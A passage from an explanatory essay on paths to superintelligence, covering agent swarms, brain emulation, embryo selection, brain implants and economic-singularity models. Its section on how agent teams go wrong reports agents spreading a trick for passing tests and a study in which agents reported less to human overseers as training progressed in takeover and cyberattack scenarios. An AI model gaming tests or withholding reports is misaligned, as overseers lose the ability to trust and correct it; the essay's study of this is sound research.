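Ord's analysis of agent swarms also found that they mainly save time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports that four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one to do equally well, but could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If this pattern held at larger scales, 10,000 agents would do as well as one agent with about 80 to 600 times as many tokens. A single agent would then need ten months to six years to match what the group did in 88 hours.

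That assumes a single agent can make good use of six years, which is doubtful. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve hours instead of six to work on a machine-learning task, and the average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours used the same amount of computing as one agent working for twelve, and gained 5.4 points.

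The main experiment compared different ways of using 100 agents on tasks that a program could score. The agents could work alone, in ten separate teams of ten, or in one big team, and only the best result counted. The teams of ten did better than the lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The researchers tried the team of 100 on four tasks, and on all four it scored lower than the teams of ten and lower than a single team of 64.

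One probable reason is that a big group tends to settle on a single approach, while separate teams can make different mistakes. Coordination also takes more work as a group grows. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of software agents, adding agents at first reduced the tokens each one used and later increased them. A million agents might therefore do best as many small, competing teams, if somebody could recognize the best answer.

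In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extra agents help much more with speed than with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Most of these experiments support that view, but not all. When Wang and colleagues had agents turn a difficult theorem into a form that a computer could check, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100, while the average team of ten scored 23 and the best team scored 55. Cooperation did more than save time in this case. However, the model was fairly small, and a stronger model gained less from teamwork on tasks it could already do easily.

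### How teams go wrong

Fast sharing is one of the main advantages of AI groups, but it could spread bad habits as easily as good ideas. If ten thousand agents copied a trick for passing a test, they would seem very productive until somebody checked their work. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how to protect networks of agents from persuasion cascades, in which one agent convinces the next.

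The agents may not report such a trick themselves, either. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in takeover, cyberattack and whistleblowing scenarios during training. No agent took control from humans or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But as training went on, the agents reported less to human overseers in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting dipped and then recovered.

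Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, a group trained only to succeed together may become harder to supervise as it gets better at its work.

### Ideas that no member could have

Naam also doubts that any number of today's agents could make the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement might need. The general objection is that a group can't have an idea if none of its members can.

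The history of science only partly supports this. Every idea in it came from a human-level mind, but hardly any of those minds could have had their ideas alone. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. He probably also needed the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s and which Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn. A group can therefore make an idea possible for one of its members by doing the earlier work and leaving that member free to think.

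A group can also produce something too large for any one person. About a hundred mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, and the proof filled thousands of pages of journal articles. But every step was within somebody's ability. There is no clear case in history of a group finding an idea that no member could have had, even with all the earlier work available. If superintelligence needs such ideas, adding more human-level minds may not help.

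Some definitions of superintelligence don't require thoughts that are beyond a human. In the DeepMind definition, the experts to be outperformed get ten years to work on their problem, but they are human-level minds too. A group of human-level AI systems could outperform them by being larger, faster or better coordinated. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's AI, would count as superintelligent.

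Adding more agents might still not be enough, because the same definition requires the work to take perhaps a tenth of the time. If three of the experts' ten years went to steps that had to be done in sequence, extra agents couldn't finish in one year. Each agent would also have to think faster, and even that wouldn't shorten a three-year experiment. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about research in general. Forecasters need to know both how much research effort there will be and how much of it people and machines can use at once.

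The objection is much stronger against Vinge's strong superhumanity, which requires a better mind rather than more minds. A large enough group might be able to design such a mind, but that would be using AI to build better AI.

### Reinvesting the savings

A collective of agents can become superintelligent without improving itself if people keep buying chips and organizing the agents. The process becomes a self-improvement loop when the collective uses the savings from specialization to grow. Genewein and colleagues call this cooperative self-improvement and distinguish it from simply making a group bigger.

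Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 general-purpose agents. It replaces them with specialists that do the same work with 20% less computing, so the same chips can run 125. The larger group has enough work for narrower specialists, such as an agent that only checks the statistics in medical papers, and these save another 20%. If every round saved 20%, the company would have more than 1,000 agents after eleven rounds without buying more chips. If the saving instead halved each round, to 10%, then 5% and so on, the group would level off at about 154.

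Even a steady 20% wouldn't amount to an explosion unless the rounds also got shorter.

Human societies have gained a great deal from specialization, but in AI groups it is still mostly superficial. The specialists are usually the same model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel. The agents that rebuilt programs developed their own specialities, but the results don't separate the benefit of specializing from the benefit of having more agents. Genewein and colleagues think cooperative self-improvement could play either a major or a minor role.

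A group can also spend its spare capacity on AI research, where the exponent λ from the standard model of research applies. Ord's estimate that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times the tokens implies a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Clark reports that Ord had hoped for a lower figure because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

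## Could emulated brains or enhanced humans become superintelligent?

People could start with the human brain and copy it, improve it or connect it to a machine, instead of building a mind from scratch. Vinge called making people smarter "intelligence amplification". He expected it to be easier than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems, so engineers could add to a human mind without first working out what a mind is. In 1993, he thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

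For some years, a good chess player working with a computer could beat the best chess programs. The programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Alpöge described a similar shift within a single proof, when Claude pulled far ahead near the end. A person with better and better tools may therefore end up contributing very little. Making the person smarter requires changing the brain itself or moving it onto faster hardware.

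### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation would turn a particular person's brain into software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, split the job into three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images have to show details of about 5 nanometres.
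2. Translation. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimates how each part behaves.
3. Simulation. A computer runs the resulting model and connects it to a simulated or robotic body.

In principle, people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need to know which details to copy, though, and neuroscientists don't yet know that. Emulation depends on the brain having a level below which the details stop mattering, just as a computer engineer can ignore the exact currents in a chip and track only ones and zeros. If there is no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude, whole brain emulation isn't feasible.

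Most experts at their 2007 workshop put the necessary level somewhere in this table:

| What the model keeps track of | Operations per second for one human brain | Year when $1 million would buy enough processing power, as estimated in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires and the state of its synapses | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
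| Also the concentrations of chemicals inside it | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |

The ranges are wide because the estimates use two different trends in computer prices. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if simulating the brain at the electrical level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

A brain emulation has to behave like the original brain for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style closely, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

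### From flies to people

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first complete map, of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

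A human brain has 86 billion neurons. Mapping them at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1, the total would be $86 billion. The cost for a human brain may be higher than that, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of flies and fish.

Most of the cost of mapping a brain would come from correcting the reconstruction software's mistakes. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Taking the images would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Better AI could remove much of this expense, so the cost of emulating a brain depends partly on progress in AI. Januszewski and Jain report that their reconstruction software became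 faster and more accurate when they added artificial neurons to its training data.

A wiring map also leaves out most of the chemistry that determines how strongly a neuron responds, because electron microscopes reveal little about it. Researchers therefore need recordings from living brains as well, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every spike. For this reason, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the shortage of good data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

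In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean simulated dust off its antennae, and ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the brain as a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds sensory signals from the virtual body into the brain model and sends the activity of a few selected neurons back to the body. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, then moves the legs. The model can't learn, and what the fly sees hardly affects what it does.

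The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon said it had "uploaded" a fly, and that a group of neuroscientists responded within two weeks with a deliberately absurd experiment. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. The researchers routed signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained another network to turn the worm's output into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain.

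Eon's model is more meaningful than that, because its engineers used neurons known to be involved in turning, grooming and feeding. But they chose by hand how strongly those neurons affect the body, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model is right. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a better test in 2008, which is to train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training.

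*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that a brain with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars. Emulating a human brain would take more than $10 billion and an international effort that is itself about a decade or more away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". That is roughly consistent with Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which found a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation is feasible.

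### What a copied mind could do

A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would have only ordinary intelligence, but it could become part of a superintelligence because its owners could run it faster and copy it. The DeepMind standard comes to roughly 300,000 person-years of expert work done in one year. Three hundred emulated experts running at a thousand times human speed would work the same number of hours in that year.

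That would take a lot of hardware. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, so one running a thousand times faster would cost as much as a thousand running at normal speed. By the lowest estimate in the table above, running the equivalent of 300,000 emulations at normal speed needs 3 × 10^23 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 10^15, so this would require about 300 million of them. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that shortcuts might reduce the requirement drastically, but the first emulation would probably be expensive and rather slow.

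Speed and copying would give emulations Vinge's weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would require changes to the mind itself, and Hanson thinks brains are so complex and poorly understood that engineers could make only a limited set of useful tweaks. He also expects emulated minds to become inflexible with experience, as people do, and to stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries. An emulated scientist who planned to spend a subjective millennium designing a better mind would therefore need to hand the project to younger copies.

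Emulation would make the brain much easier to study. A neuroscientist could copy an emulation, change one thing in the copy, give both versions the same problem and compare every neuron. The neuroscientist might also be an emulation, and one running at a thousand times human speed could do a year of this research in less than nine hours. If the changes made the researchers better at finding further changes, the process could become an intelligence explosion. The experiments would also raise ethical problems about the failed versions.

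### An economy of emulations

Hanson is more interested in what would happen if nobody improved the emulations much. In his essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he argues that they would remove the main limit on economic growth, which is the slow supply of skilled workers. Factories can produce machines much faster than families and schools can raise and train people, but a bakery that doubles its ovens and keeps the same bakers won't bake twice as much bread. With emulations, factories could make the workers too, so labour, machines and output could double together until land or raw materials ran short.

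The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and lately about every 15 years. Hanson estimates that an emulation economy would double every month or faster, based partly on this pattern and partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods. The historical pattern is weak evidence because it contains only two earlier jumps. The factory argument is stronger, but it assumes that nothing else, such as building permits or power lines, delays the factories.

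Competition between copies would push wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware. Most people would have to retire, and Hanson expects them to live comfortably off investments in the new economy, though people without investments would not have this income. Employers could train one emulation and copy it many times, or make a copy for an hour's work and then end it. The era might last only a year or two, but a typical emulation, running a thousand times faster than a person, could experience one or two thousand years in that time.

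If the number of emulations doubled every month, a thousand of them would become about four million within a year. Together they might well be a collective superintelligence, even though no individual had become smarter. This growth would be extremely fast, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion if the doubling time stayed the same. Hanson thinks the growth would come mainly from making more workers and machines, and that the emulations' speed would add little.

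The scenario depends on emulations arriving well before human-level AI. Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway there when emulations arrived. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he supposes that AI would still need as much progress as normally accompanies ten doublings of the economy, which would take ten months if the economy doubled every month. By late 2026, however, Claude had helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the largest finished brain map was of a fly's brain, so emulations now look much more likely to come second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a smaller role for emulations, as a source of trusted human judgement while others develop superintelligent AI, but they would still have to arrive in time.

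### Choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and doctors choose one to implant. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by choosing the embryo with the most favourable genes.

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. Suppose that half of this variance comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, and that half of that genetic variance occurs between siblings rather than between families. The genetic variance among one couple's embryos is then about 56, which is a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from the best of ten embryos is 1.54 times 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

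Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. Under the same assumptions, selecting the best of 100 embryos gains about 19 points, and selecting the best of 1,000 gains about 24.

The calculation assumes that a DNA test can perfectly identify the best embryo. HedWeb (2026), the website of the philosopher David Pearce, mentions validation data from late 2025 in which a test explained 16% of the variance in cognitive ability, though this second-hand figure is best treated as rough. A perfect test would explain 50% in the example above. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance explained, so selecting from ten embryos with the 16% test would gain about 6.5 points instead of 11.5. The real gain could be smaller, because genetic tests often predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers.

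Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They thought it could do far more if combined with eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Biologists would pick the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, combine them with those from other selected embryos, and choose again from the resulting embryos. No child would have to be born between rounds, so a round might take months instead of decades. If every round added 11.5 IQ points, ten rounds would add 115.

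Nobody has tested the assumptions behind that total. Biologists would have to make healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and keep harmful mutations from building up over many rounds in the laboratory. Each round also uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The most doubtful assumption is that the effects keep adding up. Researchers measure each gene variant's effect in ordinary people, who have a mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants. A variant that adds half a point in them might do nothing, or cause harm, in a child who had almost all the other helpful ones. Testing this would take about twenty years, because the child would have to grow up first.

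Even if it worked, an IQ of 215 would be hard to interpret, since IQ tests rank people against each other and the child would have no peers to be compared with. Chalmers thought 90 extra points might be enough for AI+ but nowhere near enough for AI++, so such people would at best meet the loosest definitions of superintelligence. They would still have one body each and think at the speed of living neurons.

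### Wiring brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain or send signals into it, and so far they are mainly used to help people with paralysis. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who had lost the ability to speak clearly could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, with roughly one word in four wrong. That is about 30 bits a second, counting five bits for each letter. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. A dozen people had received its implant by September 2025.

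These results matter greatly to the patients, but they restore abilities that most people already have. The data rates are also below the 100 bits a second that Vinge thought would be very useful to stroke patients. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, if surgeons could place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

Bostrom doubted that faster connections between brains and computers would make people much smarter. In *Superintelligence*, he pointed out that the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second. You can see a whole page of a physics textbook at a glance, but you may need ten minutes to understand it, and sending the page straight to your brain wouldn't shorten that time. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores ideas in its own way. For most other purposes,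 a screen and a keyboard provide the same information without the risks of surgery.

His argument is strong against implants that only deliver data, but weaker against a device that does some of the thinking, such as an artificial working memory that lets someone keep fifty things in mind instead of a handful. To build one, engineers would need to know how the brain represents those things. And if the device did most of the thinking, the resulting superintelligence would be mainly AI.

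Vinge saw that adding a new high-bandwidth pathway to an adult brain would be far harder than using an existing one. He suggested implanting the electrodes in an embryo while its brain was still forming, so that the brain could organise itself around them, and proposed trying this in animals first. In people, this method would take as long as raising a child.

### Which loops could explode

Any of these methods could in principle reinforce itself, because smarter people would be better at making people smarter. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicts such a loop. "Biohackers" would use narrow AI to edit single genes, then clusters, and eventually hundreds of genes at a time, and their improved minds would help them find the next changes. In this account, humans become superintelligent themselves instead of being overtaken by a separate superintelligence.

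How explosive such a loop could be depends largely on its generation time. The lengths below are rough guesses:

| Method | What has to happen in one round | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection or editing | Children grow up, train as scientists and find better genetic changes | 25 to 30 years |
| Brain implants | Researchers design an implant, test it on volunteers and start using it themselves | 5 to 10 years |
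| Emulations on better chips | Emulated engineers design chips and factories make them | 1 to 3 years |
| Emulations with altered minds | Emulated neuroscientists test changes on copies of themselves | Weeks, perhaps days |

Cells may go through ten rounds of selection in the laboratory in a few years, but this doesn't shorten the 25 years the resulting children need to grow up and start doing research.

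Suppose the first genetically improved generation is 10% more capable than its parents, and the next three improve by 20%, 40% and 80%. Progress accelerates, as in an intelligence explosion, but the four generations take a century and leave people about 3.3 times as capable as they were at the start. A laboratory that produced a new AI model every six months would go through 200 generations in the same time. Pearce begins the essay by acknowledging that genetic evolution is slow and progress in AI is fast. AI might find the right edits quickly, but it couldn't make children grow up any sooner. Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait, but their brains have already done most of their growing.

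The limits on the other improvement loops are all biological, so they don't apply to emulations. Emulations don't need childhoods, they can test a change within hours, and their rounds of improvement could get shorter as their hardware improved. They would still have to wait for factories to build that hardware.

### Better researchers

Enhanced people could bring about superintelligence without being superintelligent themselves, by being better at AI research. Shulman and Bostrom call human capital "a major input to scientific progress". A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high IQs. In the general population, about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If embryo selection raised a group's average by 11.5 points and left the spread unchanged, about one in 80 would exceed 145. With a gain of 6.5 points, about one in 200 would. High IQ doesn't guarantee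 good research, as Turing's contemporaries showed, but a country that used selection widely could draw its researchers from several times as many people with IQs above 145.

However, a child born from an embryo chosen today would probably not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. By then AI may be doing most AI research, since its share of the work at Anthropic rose steeply over a few months in 2026. Unless AI progress stalls for decades, embryo selection can contribute little to the first superintelligence.

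Work on emulation could help sooner, even if it only partly succeeds. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful for AI, and a good model of a fly or mouse brain might show how evolution solved problems that engineers still find hard, such as learning quickly from a few examples. A team trying to emulate a human brain might therefore give AI developers an idea they needed long before it succeeded. If that idea led to superintelligent AI, the AI could do the proofreading, work out which details matter and finish the emulation, in which case human emulation would result from superintelligence rather than lead to it.

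## Would superintelligence bring about a technological singularity?

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so in one sense his singularity has happened once a superintelligence exists, however it was created. Most other definitions also require either that the future become impossible to predict or that technology and the economy accelerate as they never have before. A superintelligence used only to prove theorems might not cause either of these changes.

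### Could anyone predict what comes next?

In 1993 Vinge described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". Most of our models of society assume that each person has one mind, which stays roughly the same and can share its thoughts only slowly, in words. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, to grow or shrink to suit a problem, and to communicate far faster than speech allows. It would be hard to say, for example, who owes a debt after the borrower and the lender have merged. Vinge thought even our ideas of good and evil depended too much on separate, unchanging minds to fit such a world.

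Five years later, Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. In Vinge's experience, critics usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, but these commenters mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all. He argued that people have abstract theories of computation, language and behaviour that apply to many kinds of mind, so they could probably understand a superhuman one at least in outline. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer.

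Other critics named limits that even a superhuman mind would face. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that such a mind almost certainly couldn't send a message faster than light, and that mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently. He added that predictions can be useful without being certain. For example, nobody could be sure before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very likely would.

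Bostrom expected economics to stay useful too, at least if several independent superintelligences competed. Each would presumably still prefer the cheaper of two equally good power supplies. Hanson also argued from selection that minds that make more copies of themselves than others do will become common, whatever else they think about.

Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the discussion, compared people facing superhuman minds to a butterfly among humans. The butterfly can't follow human thought, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, and that works fairly well. People might likewise predict a few things that matter to them about superhuman minds. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the butterfly can't use its rule to predict that people are about to pave over its meadow.

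Bostrom warned that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, there would be no point in trying to make it go well. That is a reason to hope Vinge was wrong, but it does not show that he was. Bostrom's better argument was that the builders of the first superintelligence might choose its goals. Someone who knew those goals could predict roughly what it would bring about without predicting the steps it would take. This works only if the builders give it the goals they intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

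Vinge ended up defending the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He still leaned towards the stronger claim, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

The milder claim is easy to accept if the change is slow enough. The message *Singularity* notes that most thoughtful people would find it hard to picture what our descendants will be like after another billion years of technology. Vinge's claim is radical because he expected the transformation within a few years of the first superhuman AI. So how unpredictable the future becomes depends partly on how fast technology advances.

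### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe three explosions that could follow one another:

1. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves until all AI systems together do far more thinking than all human researchers.
2. In a technology explosion, this thinking speeds up science and engineering in general.
3. In an industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so physical production grows rapidly as well.

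"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that the decade after AI matches human researchers will, more likely than not, bring as much technological progress as the last hundred years. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, people would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Politicians would still have thought at their usual speed, so it would have been like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

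The estimate applies the research equation from the models of AI progress to technology in the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ, which allows for duplicated effort, at 0.75, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which with these values improves technology by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). To get a century of such progress in a decade, research effort would have to double roughly every year, or grow about a thousandfold over the decade. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

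In the cautious scenario, AI comes to outthink all human researchers, but not through the runaway self-improvement that Good described. The scenario assumes no software feedback loop and no further growth in the size of training runs. The fivefold growth comes from doubling the computing power for running AI each year, multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. Technological progress in general isn't self-sustaining either, since a software loop would die out with a λ/β ratio of only 0.3, and the speed-up comes from an enormous number of new researchers.

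But research also needs laboratories. Wages make up about 70% of research spending, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use this figure to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for missing equipment. On that basis, a thousand times as much thinking in the same laboratories is equivalent to 126 times as much research effort (1,000^0.7). If instead every project has to go through its steps in order and physical work takes 30% of the time, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only 3.3 times as fast.

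MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for optimism. Mathematics and computer science need few experiments, and in some other fields researchers could use simulations or reanalyze old data. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth using millions of years of AI thinking to design each one well. To account for the remaining delays, they assume that making a century of progress in a decade would take ten times more research effort than the simple model implies. Their cautious scenario still provides far more effort than that.

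In a footnote, they consider a less favourable model suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. In this model, multiplying research effort by ten million raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. If the effort rises steadily through the decade, growth averages about seven times the old rate, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this model.

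AI researchers are divided about a similar claim. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers were asked whether AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this claim about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in earlier surveys since 2016.

### Factories that build factories

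Robots controlled by human-level AI could remove the shortage of workers that limits industry today, much as emulated workers do in Hanson's economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that each build another in two years. If three-quarters of them do this while the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years, growing about 32% a year. Building a high-tech factory now takes one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months.

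They make a similar calculation for a robot that costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock. It works about five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, the robot pays for itself in less than six months. The return would fall as robots became common and drove down the price of their work. The robot also has to do the job as well as the employee, but in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person".

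Energy wouldn't limit this growth for a while. People use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, so energy use could increase a hundredfold and still be only 1% of what the Earth receives. If energy use doubled every two and a half years, a hundredfold increase would take about seventeen years.

### The slowest tenth

Economists often doubt that the whole economy could grow like this. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that when an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy often shrinks. Farming once employed a large part of the American workforce and now accounts for less than 1% of national output. Spending shifts to whatever is still slow and expensive to produce, so growth comes to depend on work that is "essential and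 yet hard to improve".

Suppose a new power station takes 90 months of design, paperwork and planning, then 10 months of building work. If a superintelligence does the first part instantly, the project still takes 10 months. That is ten times faster than before, but more intelligence won't shorten the project further unless it also speeds up the building work.

| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Time the project still takes | Speed-up |
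|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 months | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 months | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 month | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 3 days | 1,000 times |

Most of the gains from automation come late, because automating the first 90% of the work makes it ten times faster and automating the next 9% makes it ten times faster again. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks "weak links" and argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so by the same arithmetic Jones calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

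Forecasts based on weak-links models can be very modest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits such a model to American economic history. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes the paper's estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Even so, Jones says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026).

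Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers. The post predicts at least 30%, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

We can't learn much from the modest forecasts about a world with superintelligence. In the past, machines took over one task at a time, and people kept the rest. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at virtually all intellectual work, so once there is enough computing power to run it widely, nearly all the intellectual weak links disappear together. The physical weak links remain, along with any work that people insist on having a human do.

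Weak links can also make AI more dangerous. Jones points out that damaging a single link can have severe consequences, so an AI that is superhuman only at programming could do great harm if someone used it to attack the financial system. AI could therefore cause a break in history while adding little to economic growth.

### Tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that economic growth was about to accelerate sharply. In his model, whether it does depends on how easily computers and information can replace workers and other ordinary inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes over more of the work and earns a growing share of income. If it is below 1, the input's share of income shrinks, as farming's did.

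Suppose an economy has a fixed number of workers, and a fifth of all income goes to the owners of computers. If the amount of work the computers can do grows by 10% a year, the economy at first grows by 2% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between computers and workers is 1.25, growth rises to about 4% after fifty years and more than 6% after a hundred. If it is 0.8, growth falls to 0.7% and then 0.2%, even though the computers improve just as fast.

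Nordhaus ran a similar simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and derived six predictions that he could check against economic data. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should have been rising towards 100%, but American workers still receive more than half of income. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates pointed the opposite way on four of the six. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100.

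Nordhaus's revised version appeared in a journal in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so the results can't reflect the AI systems built since then. Tests of this kind might also give very little warning. In the earlier example of a slow takeoff, the economy's annual growth rate rose from 2% to 100% in four years. And since there was no superintelligence to observe, the tests can't show how one would affect growth.

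### Who sets the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But an AI that discovers drugs faster doesn't cure anyone until the drugs have gone through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. They criticise people who assume that a superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

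In 1998 the philosopher Max More had made much the same argument to Vinge. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of companies, governments and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace.

A superintelligence could speed up some of these slow processes too. It might design a clinical trial that needs fewer patients, plan a building site so that no crew waits for another, or help a regulator check an application in an hour. But if a drug's side effect takes five years to develop, a trial would still need five years to detect it, unless simulations became good enough to replace the patients.

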